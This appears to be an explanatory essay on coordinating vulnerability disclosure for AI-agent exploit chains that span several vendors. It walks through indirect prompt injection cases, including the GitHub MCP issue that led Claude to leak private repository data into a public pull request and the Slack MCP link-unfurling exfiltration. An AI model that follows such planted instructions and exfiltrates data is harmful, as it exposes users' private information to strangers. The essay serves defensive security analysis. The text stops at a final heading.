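# Coordinating disclosure of AI agent exploit chains that span several vendors

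## How an attack on an AI agent comes to involve several companies

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker privately about a security flaw and holding back the details until the maker has had time to fix it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, says the security community developed the practice over about three decades. In its simplest form, it involves only the person who found the flaw and the company that made the product.

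AI agents complicate that arrangement. An agent is an AI system that can act as well as write. It reads messages and files, looks things up, and changes things in other programs, many of them made by other companies. An attack on an agent can therefore pass through several companies' products in an exploit chain, a sequence of steps that must all work before any harm occurs. Each step is a link, and a link's owner is the party that can change how that step works.

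### Agents, models and the Model Context Protocol

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, published joint guidance on AI agents. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), defines agentic AI as AI that can make decisions and carry out multiple tasks with little or no human oversight. A large language model makes the decisions, but on its own it only produces text. An application around the model turns some of that text into actions.

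Many agents reach outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, traces a request through an assistant that plans a foreign trip. The user types a sentence into an application, which passes it to the model. The model interprets it and writes a structured request, such as one for flights on a certain date. An MCP client, which is software inside the application, translates the request into the protocol's format and sends it to an MCP server. The server matches the request to a tool, the tool does the job, and the result returns the same way.

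The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. In the architecture described in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host creates a separate client for each server, holds the full conversation and enforces the rules on consent. A server receives only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. Material from all the servers therefore comes together only in the host.

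The model chooses which tools to call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol doesn't require any particular way of asking. The NSA guide quotes the protocol's own documentation as saying that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Whoever builds the host or the server has to enforce them. A later revision of the specification moved even more security decisions to server developers and platform operators, according to an analysis by the internet company Akamai that SecurityWeek reported in 2026. The protocol also no longer belongs to one company. Anthropic contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation, to which Block and OpenAI also contributed founding projects.

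### Instructions hidden in data

A model receives the application's instructions, the user's request, and whatever its tools have fetched as one run of text. If someone has planted a command in the fetched material, the model may obey it, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Hidden text on the page was enough to steer the chatbot, so the attacker didn't need access to the user's account or computer.

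*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. SQL injection was a similar weakness in databases, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by making the database treat such text only as data. They can't do the same with a language model, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated.

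*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks of this kind.

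Those rates are low, but repeated attempts take little effort. If each try were independent, which is only roughly true, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 140 tries at the lower rate and eight at the higher. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a higher average success rate. An AI judge counted 19.6% of its attack runs as successful, and a stricter rule-based check counted 15.4%. The two studies are hard to compare directly because the competition's rates include every failed draft a contestant tried. But some attacks succeeded in both, so a company can't assume that its agent will ignore a planted command.

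### A poisoned support ticket

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses a help desk from one company, a customer database from a second and an email service from a third, each with its own MCP server. The shop has connected all three to a fourth company's AI assistant, which runs on a fifth company's model. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the new support tickets.

| Link | What happens | Owner | What the owner can reply |
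|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger files a ticket with instructions hidden in the text | Help-desk vendor | A public form has to accept text from the public |
| 2 | The assistant fetches the ticket and gives it to the model | Assistant maker | The employee asked for the tickets |
| 3 | The model follows the hidden instructions | Model developer | This is a known weakness of all language models |
| 4 | The assistant requests another customer's record, and the database server returns it | Database vendor, within access rights that the shop set | The request came from an authorised account |
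| 5 | The assistant emails the record to the stranger | Email vendor | The service sends the mail its customers tell it to send |

A private record has now left the shop, and the third link was the only one where a component did something its maker did not want. Several of the parties could have broken the chain. For example, the assistant maker could have required a click before any email is sent, and the shop could have given the assistant an account with access to fewer records. Each change would make things less convenient for someone, and no single party is obviously responsible for making it.

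In 2025 a team at General Analysis demonstrated an attack much like the one in the example. They planted instructions in the data fields of a test database hosted by Supabase, a database company. If a developer then read those fields with an agent in Cursor, another company's AI code editor, the agent would copy private data into a field the attacker could see. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the headline on the team's write-up was "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database," which attributes the whole chain to Supabase even though it also involved Cursor.

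The developer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, lists three ingredients that make such attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. He had been very concerned that people would combine several MCP servers, each supplying one ingredient. In the invented shop, none of the three services would be dangerous in this way alone. The database supplies the private data, the help desk lets in the malicious instructions, and the email service can send the information out.

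### Disclosure between one finder and one vendor

Most disclosures involve a single vendor. A finder, the person or organisation that identifies a potential vulnerability, writes privately to the vendor's security address with enough evidence to reproduce the problem. The vendor acknowledges the report, tests it and confirms it. Its engineers then write a fix during the embargo, a period in which both sides agree to keep the flaw secret. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. The advisory normally includes a CVE ID, the flaw's public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

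Disclosure can stall at any stage. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) argues, drawing on earlier studies, that delivery, acknowledgment, acceptance and remediation are separate events, so a vendor can acknowledge a report without accepting it, or accept it without shipping a fix. It also notes that disclosure gets harder when a finding crosses organisational boundaries.

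The main written rules for cases with several vendors are the *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). They were published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle vulnerability reports. FIRST's members wrote the guidelines because earlier work on disclosure had concentrated on one researcher dealing with one vendor. The guidelines cite a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and only 4% published everything immediately.

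The guidelines sort participants by their place in the supply chain. A vendor is whoever developed a product or service or is responsible for maintaining it. An upstream vendor provides a product or technology that a downstream vendor uses in its own product. Peer vendors are at the same level of the supply chain. They may have built the same technology independently or both build on the same upstream technology, as the Linux distributors Red Hat and SUSE do. A coordinator is an optional participant who helps finders and vendors handle and disclose vulnerability information.

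One case in the guidelines shows why these relations matter. In June 2015 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a bug without recognising it as a vulnerability, and it did not receive a CVE ID until May 2016. Downstream vendors who had taken the new version had the fix eleven months before those who patched only bugs with CVE IDs.

The vocabulary only partly fits the invented shop. The model developer is upstream of the assistant maker, but the help-desk, database and email vendors supply nothing to one another. They could loosely be called peers, since each has built an MCP server, but they are connected in this attack because a customer plugged all three into the same assistant. FIRST's definitions have no word for that relation. FIRST also advises vendors to set up contacts with their upstream and downstream vendors in advance, which is sound advice for suppliers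 but much harder to follow when the customer chooses which products to combine.

### What agent chains do to the two-party model

Ordinary disclosure is based on the assumptions that the flaw is in one product, that the product's vendor can fix it, and that the finder and the vendor agree it is a flaw.

FIRST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that can be exploited, so a finder naturally looks for the component that contains the weakness. In the shop example, however, the harm comes from the combination of components. The NSA guide likewise treats risks in MCP systems generally, such as one component's unchecked trust in another's output, as problems that a patch at one endpoint cannot remove. There is some case for placing the flaw in the assistant, because the parts come together in that product and the MCP documentation makes the host responsible for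 enforcing security boundaries. But the assistant maker may never have heard of the help-desk vendor, and it did not decide which records the assistant's account could open.

Repair is also harder than for an ordinary bug, whose owner can change the source code. The model developer owns the step where the agent goes wrong, but David C argues that no available change will fully fix it. Developers can reduce the weakness, and the seventeen-fold spread between models in the competition suggests that some have done so much more than others. For the remaining risk, David C recommends safeguards in conventional code that limit what the system can do. One rule he passes on is that a model reading a party's text should have only that party's privileges while it does so. An assistant reading a stranger's ticket would then be unable to open customer records. The assistant maker could write this rule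 and the shop could approximate it with permissions, but the model developer cannot impose it on either of them.

Vendors have always rejected some reports, and FIRST lists disagreement over whether a flaw exists among the reasons fixes never arrive. What counts as a flaw is less settled for AI products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed AI, 71% of those dealing with prompt injection accepted it as in scope, compared with 27% for jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its own rules. Some of these policies will have changed since.

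Piao and colleagues also set out an outcome-based view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. That seems right, but it would determine only whether the shop has a security problem, not who is responsible for it.

### One defect in many products

Disclosure across many companies is not new. FIRST illustrates its difficulties with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL made public in 2014, in which a missing length check let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. A huge number of vendors had to act because their products contained the library. But there was only one defect, in code that one project maintained. Once that project fixed it, downstream vendors had to adopt the fix and pass it on.

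Even when vendors have made the same mistake separately, they can share what they know about it. The guidelines describe httpoxy, a weakness in how many web server environments handled requests. People discovered it in 2001 and rediscovered it several times, but vendors didn't investigate it widely until 2016, after someone found an exploit in use. That investigation led to 14 CVE IDs. Agent software has shared defects too, and *FLARE-AI* points to flaws that affect many models or providers at once. Because so many parties can be affected, the hard part in all these cases is finding everyone who has the defect and keeping it secret until enough of them are ready.

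The shop's chain involves five vendors, which a finder could quickly list. The finder would have to describe a different behaviour to each vendor, whereas with Heartbleed a finder could have sent them all the same letter. Four of the vendors could check their part against the documentation and find nothing wrong. The fifth, the model developer, would recognise a weakness it already knows about and cannot remove.

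## The 2025 GitHub MCP leak: a chain that no single patch could close

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published an attack on AI agents that work with the code-hosting site GitHub. Willison listed his three ingredients in a comment on their post, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, and noted that GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three by itself.

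GitHub keeps software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository to report a bug or ask for something, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The MCP server lets an agent read and write repositories, issues and pull requests on a user's behalf.

### From a public issue to a public pull request

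Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one that held a simple Pacman game. They used GitHub's server to connect the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was then very new. The attacker only had to open one issue on the Pacman repository, asking whoever handled it to collect information about the project's author and publish it.

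The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. The agent listed them, read the planted one, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a new pull request on the Pacman repository. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. In *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, heise online noted that this information did not go straight into the project's own files. But anyone could already read it in the pull request.

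Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so the user could have stopped the agent. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but give no figure. Users can also click through the prompts one by one without reading them. DevClass, in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, called this confirmation fatigue and noted that a prompt only protects someone who checks every detail of the action. A commenter in a Hacker News thread about the post therefore overstated the case in objecting that the attack only works if the user has switched off a safeguard. In this chain, the user had asked for the issues, so the first call would have looked normal. The user's last chance to catch the leak was the request to create the pull request, and they would have had to read the proposed text to notice it. A vendor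 might still cite the user's approval as a reason to refuse a report.

### Toxic agent flows

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner call this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. They contrast it with tool poisoning, an earlier attack on MCP that uses malicious tools. A toxic agent flow can occur even when every tool is genuine and works correctly.

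In July 2025 Invariant Labs turned the idea into a method of analysis. Its software draws a graph of the orders in which an agent could call its tools. It marks how far each tool's data can be trusted, how sensitive that data is and whether the tool can send data out, then scores the sequences that could cause a leak. Invariant looks at sequences because an agent may combine its tools in any way while it runs. GitHub counts 27 tools in two of its server's groups, and a set of 27 tools has about 134 million subsets. A vendor that reviews its tools one at a time could approve all of them and still miss a leak that comes from combining them.

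### The links and their owners

| Link | Owner | What it did as designed | What the owner could change | What the change would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code platform | GitHub | Let a stranger open an issue on a public repository | Limit who can open issues | Outside users could not report bugs |
| MCP server | GitHub | Returned the issue and the private files, then created the pull request, all within the token's rights | Withhold outsiders' text, or refuse to mix public and private repositories | The agent could not sort outsiders' bug reports, or could not work across repositories |
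| Client (Claude Desktop) | Anthropic | Ran the tool calls, with the user's approval for each one or under "Always Allow" | Block public posts once private data has entered the session | Some legitimate posts would fail or need another approval |
| Model (Claude 4 Opus) | Anthropic | Followed instructions in its input, though these came from a stranger | Train the model to resist planted instructions | More training, with no guarantee that it always works |
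| Access token | The user, within the options GitHub offers | Opened the user's private repositories as well as the public one | Cover one repository only | A separate token for each project, and no tasks across projects |

The five links have only three owners, and one is the user, so a finder would have had just two companies to notify.

Anthropic could not have closed the chain through the model alone. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner chose a model they considered highly aligned, and it still followed a fairly simple request. They add that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors also miss the attack. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran suggests that training can make this link less reliable for an attacker, but training has not removed the link.

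### Whether GitHub's server was vulnerable

The headline and opening of Invariant's post present the problem as GitHub's. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner announce "a critical vulnerability with the official GitHub MCP server." Further down, they write that the vulnerability is "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub alone cannot resolve it by patching the server. They want it fixed in the agent system, the software around the model that controls which tool calls go ahead.

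Both statements can be true if "vulnerability" means that people who use the server are at risk. But a GitHub engineer who read only the opening would look for a bug in the server, while one who read the later passage might tell the finders to contact Anthropic. heise online and DevClass both reported that the problem was not in the server's code.

Commenters on Hacker News also disagreed about this. One said the server was definitely at fault, because it should never let an agent mix public and private repositories. Another replied that these were separate tool calls and asked how the server could know they were related. A third suggested that the server could ask the user to confirm any write to a public repository.

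The reply about separate calls is weaker than it looks, because a single server handled every GitHub call in this chain, and requests for files or pull requests name the repository they concern. Invariant's suggested rule for its own product uses only that information. It stops the agent if one call names a different repository from the call before. GitHub could in principle have put the same rule in its server, but the rule would have blocked some useful work. For example, in a 2025 guide to the server, GitHub suggests asking an agent to list critical security alerts "across all my repos" and create issues for them.

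So Invariant's claim that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem seems too strong for the chain it demonstrated. The claim is more convincing for agents connected to several servers. If an agent could also send email, it could read a private file through GitHub's server and send it out through the email server. GitHub's server would receive only an ordinary request for a file.

Invariant also had a commercial reason to want the fix in the agent system. Its post recommends two of its own products that work there: Guardrails, which enforces rules on tool calls, and MCP-scan, which looks for security problems in MCP connections. The post also invites readers to join an early-access programme. Snyk, a larger security company, bought Invariant in June 2025 and added toxic flow analysis to its own products. DevClass noted the promotion and said that such tools were not a complete fix either. This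 casts little doubt on the attack itself, since Invariant published the malicious issue and the agent's full record, but it is a reason to look for other support before accepting Invariant's view of where the fix belongs.

### Would a token for one repository have prevented it?

An early commenter on Hacker News said the user should not have given the agent such a powerful token. An access token is a credential that lets software act for a user, and GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that work only on chosen repositories. If the token in the demonstration had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused every request for the private files.

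The reply is right about this leak, because a narrow token doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on the user reading every prompt. But it wouldn't stop the injection. The agent could still follow a stranger's instructions inside the Pacman repository, or leak private data it could reach through another service.

Beurer-Kellner agreed in the thread that overly broad tokens are part of the problem, but said that people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. One commenter could imagine users looking at the 20 or 30 separate permissions, giving up and making a token that never expires and can access everything. Another said that this had happened to him. A third had created a second GitHub account just to limit what Google's coding agent could reach.

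These are only anecdotes, but GitHub has also encouraged broad access. In the same 2025 guide, GitHub says one advantage of its hosted server is that users sign in once and have the permissions "handled for you." GitHub gives better advice in the server's June 2026 instructions, which recommend minimal permissions and separate tokens for different projects. But the minimal permissions it lists include "repo," which on GitHub's older, classic tokens covers private repositories as well as public ones. In January 2026 GitHub made the server hide any tool that a classic token lacks permission to use, which limits the actions an agent can take but not the repositories it can take them in.

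If the fix is a narrower token, users have to make the change themselves. A finder can't report the problem privately to every user with a broad token, and a public warning would also inform attackers. But GitHub has some control, because it designs the sign-in page and decides which access is easiest to grant. A report could have asked it for a simpler way to connect an agent to one repository.

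### What is known about notification and CVE IDs

It is unclear whether Invariant warned anyone before publishing. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner give no disclosure timeline and do not mention contacting GitHub or Anthropic. The reports by heise online and DevClass contain no comment from GitHub. Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, a case note published to promote an auditing tool for agents, says its author could find no vendor response. It also says that in August 2025 a community member filed an issue reproducing the attack, and that the issue went stale without an official reply. GitHub may still have discussed the matter privately with Invariant.

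Herkos also records that the leak has no CVE ID. GitLab's list of security advisories for the server (2026) has one entry, for a different flaw. That flaw was in lockdown mode, a safeguard that GitHub added to the server in December 2025. When several people used the same server, lockdown mode checked everyone's permissions with the first user's credentials. Positive Technologies (2026), a security company, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-48529, with a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10 and affected versions from 0.22.0 to 1.1.1.

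The mistake in the safeguard therefore has a CVE ID, but the leak that the safeguard could have prevented does not. The mistake is easier to catalogue because it has a definite location in the code and a range of affected versions. The CVE programme mainly counts flaws that are independently fixable, meaning that one can be repaired without repairing another, and it is hard to identify such a flaw in the leak. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of Invariant's post, so there is a public record of the leak outside the CVE system.

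### What GitHub changed afterwards

GitHub's announcements of its later safeguards do not mention Invariant, so it is hard to tell how much Invariant's post influenced those safeguards. On 13 August 2025 GitHub announced that its hosted server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens, and block any that it found. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other kinds of data, so it would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, where the pull request contained a project name, a plan to move and a salary.

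On 10 December 2025 GitHub added two more protections. The server now removes invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests by default. This would not have helped either, because Invariant's malicious issue was in plain text. The other protection, lockdown mode, has to be turned on by users and withholds issues and comments in public repositories if they were written by anyone without push access, the right to change the code directly.

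Lockdown mode would have broken the chain, because the agent would have received an error instead of the planted issue. By the time DevClass covered the leak, someone had proposed a similar filter on the server's issue page. DevClass called it "interesting but crude" because it would hide many useful contributions. In the demonstration, the user wanted the agent to look through the open issues, and lockdown mode would have hidden every issue opened by an outsider. GitHub's documentation for automated workflows lists issue sorting and spam detection as cases where it can be reasonable to turn the mode off.

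Lockdown mode also has practical problems. Classmethod tested it on GitHub's repository for the server in *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026). It blocked an outsider's issue, as expected, but also one by someone who should have had push access. The error message showed that the tester's token could not look up the issue authors' permissions. The tester concluded that the mode suits people who work on a repository, but not those who only want to read someone else's. Lockdown mode was still optional in GitHub's June 2026 instructions.

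Microsoft, which owns GitHub, presented a more selective fix in *Information-flow control*, using an attack with the same structure as Invariant's as its first example. Its system labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and anything the agent produces from that data inherits the labels. If an agent has read both untrusted text and private data, a policy can stop it from posting in public. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue uninterrupted.

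This approach needs changes to both the server and the client. GitHub's server can add the labels if a user turns the feature on, but according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev, a separate service enforces the rules. In Microsoft's design, the client has to track the labels and check them before each call. Microsoft and GitHub built experimental support into GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent. Other clients can ignore the labels, so someone using Claude Desktop would gain nothing from them unless Anthropic added support. Microsoft doesn't sell Invariant's products, and its design lends some support to Invariant's argument for a fix in the agent system. Blocking the leak while keeping outsiders' issues readable may therefore depend on two vendors agreeing on how to do it.

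### A similar leak in 2026

In July 2026 Noma Security reported a similar leak through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents automatically on GitHub. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a setup in which the agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. A public issue led the agent to post private material in a public comment. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, the agent was using GitHub's MCP server, and the case had no CVE ID. Critics again said the researchers had given the agent too broad a token.

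This time GitHub owned the platform, the server and the software that ran the agent, so it could have changed most of the links without waiting for another vendor. The Next Web reported in *GitLost* on 8 July that GitHub had known about the planned publication but had not released a code fix or added the warning that Noma suggested for the documentation. Forkast later reported, apparently about the same case, that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the risky setup but had not issued a security advisory.

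## Chat platforms that fetch links: a chain that either of two vendors could close

The GitHub leak ended in a public pull request. An agent that can post only to a private chat channel can also leak data to a stranger, even if only colleagues read its messages, because many chat platforms automatically open the links in a message.

### How a link preview becomes a leak

In link unfurling, a chat platform automatically fetches a web address in a message to show a preview. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, the workplace chat platform's servers fetch every address in a posted message to find out whether each one leads to a page, an image or a video. They also read the title, description and picture that the site supplies for previews, and Slack shows these with the message. By default, Slack does this for messages from apps as well as from people.

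A web address can also carry data. The part after a question mark often holds something like a search term, but it can hold almost any text. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request. Suppose a message contains a link to an attacker's site with a password after the question mark. When the platform requests the page, it sends the password too, and the attacker can read it in the log.

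An attacker can get an agent to write such a link through indirect prompt injection, by planting text that tells the agent to put a link in its message and complete the address with private data. Unless the platform previews links, the attack works only if someone clicks. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that a preview makes the same type of request as a click, so the data can leave as soon as the agent posts.

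The leak requires both an agent that may follow a stranger's instructions and a platform that opens any link the agent writes. Link previews and agent posts are each harmless on their own. When a person pastes a link, they have normally chosen what is in it, and a preview saves their colleagues a click. An agent that posts a summary to a team channel is doing what its user asked.

### The 2024 warning

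In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned about this in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. His example was a Slack chatbot that can analyse websites. Instructions on a website could make the chatbot write a link containing earlier parts of the conversation, and Slack would send those parts to the site's owner when it fetched the link.

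He also described a simple fix, which is for a program that posts to Slack to set two fields, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false. Slack then doesn't fetch the links in that message. The first field covers text pages and the second covers images, video and audio. Slack tells developers to set both. If they set only one, Slack would presumably still have to fetch the link to learn which kind of content it leads to.

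Willison (2024) passed the warning on in a short post with the same title and said he hadn't thought of this kind of leak before. He said Discord, another chat platform, has the same feature. Both posts appeared before Anthropic introduced MCP, so the danger and the fix were public before anyone wrote an MCP server for Slack.

### Anthropic's Slack server and CVE-2025-34072

One of the reference MCP servers Anthropic published let agents read and post in Slack, but it did not set the two fields. In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, Rehberger demonstrates the resulting leak with two Anthropic products. In one demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to analyse a source file. Invisible instructions in the file lead the agent to take an API key for another service from the developer's settings and post it in a link. In the other, a user asks Claude Desktop to summarise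 a document and post the summary for their team. Hidden instructions in the document lead the agent to add a link containing the latest message from a different channel, and Slack sends that message to Rehberger's web server.

Users can restrict the server to a single private channel. As Rehberger points out, they might then let the agent post without approval, because the worst outcome seems to be an odd message to colleagues. The link preview makes a worse outcome possible, but a user who has never heard of unfurling would have little reason to suspect it.

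Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, and he says it is unclear whether the two are related. The security policy for the archived servers offered no fixes for vulnerabilities. After further discussion, Anthropic told him it was fine with public disclosure, and he understood that it would not publish a CVE record. The advisory does not mention a report to Slack.

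The fix was to add the same two fields to the functions that post messages and replies. Rehberger tried it and the previews stopped. But Anthropic was no longer maintaining the code, so users had to make the change themselves. The package still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, and Rehberger estimated from this that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. Downloads are a rough guide, because automated systems may download the same package many times.

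VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE IDs for some other vendors' products, published CVE-2025-34072 on 2 July 2025. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) reproduces VulnCheck's description, according to which the vulnerability is in Anthropic's server but Slack's preview bots send the requests to the attacker. The copy of the record in GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists Anthropic as the vendor and "Slack MCP Server" as the product.

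There is a good case for naming Anthropic's server in the CVE record, because the missing fields belong in its code and a developer can add them without any change at Slack. The GitHub leak that Invariant reported had no equally obvious place for a patch. But the record covers only one product that left link previews on. A company could remove Anthropic's server, mark the CVE as resolved and still have another agent posting to Slack with the same default settings.

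VulnCheck's severity score is less convincing. VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while Rehberger rated it 7.5 (high). NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, has not added its own score, and Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) lists the database's status for the flaw as "Deferred." VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* assumes that the attack needs no action by a user, although in both demonstrations the user had asked the agent to read the malicious file. It also assumes a high risk that the attacker could alter or disable other systems. An attacker could do that with a powerful leaked credential, but rarely with a leaked chat message.

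The databases also disagree about the kind of weakness involved. VulnCheck classifies it as improper input validation and exposure of sensitive information. Snyk titles it "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting," according to the related entries listed in Vulners' *CVE-2025-34072*. Snyk's title describes the prompt injection, which Rehberger's patch doesn't prevent. The patch only stops Slack from opening the link, so a person who clicks it would still leak the data.

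### Who maintains the copies?

Other software can still depend on a server after it is archived. Vulners lists 11 other packages as potentially affected because they depend on the archived server. Their developers would have to replace or patch it.

Other developers have copied the code and continued to develop it. Glama's *slack-mcp-server* describes a version from the company Zencoder as including code by Anthropic, with substantial modifications. Anthropic's licence allows this. The documentation covers posting and replying but doesn't mention previews, so it doesn't show users whether Zencoder turned them off. A tool that checks for CVE-2025-34072 by package name may miss a copy with a different name. A finder who wants to reach everyone would have to look for copies and contact each maintainer separately, as with a flaw in a shared library. Rehberger addressed part of this group by advising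 anyone who runs an "MCP Store" that hosts the server to apply a patch.

He also recommended using servers made by the vendor of the product they connect to. Slack now offers its own MCP server, which can send messages and works with Claude, Cursor and other clients. With this server, one company controls both the posting and the preview, so a finder would have an obvious place to send a report. In its overview of the server, Slack warns users to be careful when combining it with other MCP servers, but doesn't say whether links posted through it produce previews.

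A community-built alternative, *Slack MCP*, has safer defaults. Posting and previews are off until the user enables them. Users can allow previews only for websites they choose. If a message links to both an approved site and an unknown one, the server turns off previews for the whole message.

### PromptArmor's test of agents and messaging apps

In February 2026 PromptArmor invited the public to test combinations of agents and messaging apps. Participants got their agent to write a link to a test website, which recorded any preview request and the data that came with it. The site could often identify the service that made the request, such as Slack's or Telegram's preview bot, but not the agent that had written the link. Participants could "claim" a record and name the agent they had used, or report combinations that had produced no request.

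According to a summary in Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, the most frequently affected combination was Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Discord with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people talk to through messaging apps, and Slack with Cursor's Slackbot were also affected. Claude in Slack and OpenClaw in WhatsApp appeared less vulnerable.

These results can't support a ranking. People chose whether to take part and what to test, so a widely used combination could produce more reports even if it were no riskier than the rest. Participants also identified their own agents, and some may have changed the default settings. The test only showed whether a platform would fetch a link that an agent had written, not how easily an attacker could get the agent to write one.

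In Slack, Cursor's agent produced previews but Claude apparently did not, which suggests that the agent's developer can affect whether previews appear. OpenClaw produced them in Discord but apparently not in WhatsApp, which suggests that the platform can too. These results fit the idea that either vendor could close the chain, although different user settings could also explain some of them.

A third possibility is to leave the decision to the user, as OpenClaw does with its Telegram connection. PromptArmor found that this combination was exposed by default, but users could turn off link previews with one line in OpenClaw's configuration file. When PromptArmor changed the setting, the data stopped reaching the test site.

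PromptArmor proposes that messaging platforms give developers control over link previews, and that agent developers either use that control or pass the choice to users. It also wants platforms to allow different settings for different chats, so that a company could create channels safe for AI agents. Rankiteo says that fixes depend largely on the platforms, which leaves out what PromptArmor proposes for agent developers.

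The first part of the proposal doesn't go far enough, because OpenClaw and Telegram already met it and the default was still unsafe. OpenClaw could turn off link previews in Telegram, and its users could choose to do so. But most people will probably never open the configuration file, so someone has to choose a safe default for them.

### Which vendor should turn previews off?

The maker of the agent or MCP server can fix this by switching off link previews in the messages it posts. A chat platform such as Slack could also fix it by turning previews off by default for all messages from apps.

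| | Sender-side fix | Platform-side fix |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Every maker of an agent, server or connector that posts messages | The platform |
| Who is protected | People who use an updated product | Everyone whose agent posts through an app, including users of abandoned servers |
| Who remains exposed | Users of old versions, copies and products whose makers did nothing | Users whose agents post through a personal login, and users of other platforms |
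| What breaks | Previews in that product's messages | Previews from all apps, including those that don't use AI |

The sender-side fix is easy to make, and it is precise because an agent's developer knows that a language model wrote the message, while the platform may know only that it came from an app. But developers have to apply the fix everywhere their product can post. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, added the two fields to scheduled messages on 19 August 2026, to match its ordinary messages, according to the change log for its *Slack connector*. That was two years after Rehberger's first warning, and the fields are still optional.

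A platform-side fix would protect many more people at once, but it would also disrupt harmless apps. A news bot that posts articles would lose its headlines and pictures until its developer turned previews back on. The fix might also miss some agents. *Slack MCP* can use the credentials from a user's own browser session, so Slack may treat its messages as coming from a person. A per-channel setting like the one PromptArmor proposes would avoid both problems if an administrator turned it on.

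Slack users have a weaker option. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how to remove a preview from a message or hide previews generally. Removing a preview comes too late, because Slack has already fetched the link. Hiding previews is a personal display setting. Slack doesn't say that it prevents the fetch, and it probably doesn't, because other people in the channel may still need the preview.

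If someone still maintains the server, it makes sense to request the sender-side fix first, since it takes two lines and affects nobody else. But once Anthropic had archived its server, that fix was unlikely to reach most existing users. Slack was then the only vendor that could have protected them all without waiting for each one to patch or uninstall the software. That would have been a good reason to tell Slack as well, even though the CVE record attributes the flaw to Anthropic.

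### How the platforms have responded

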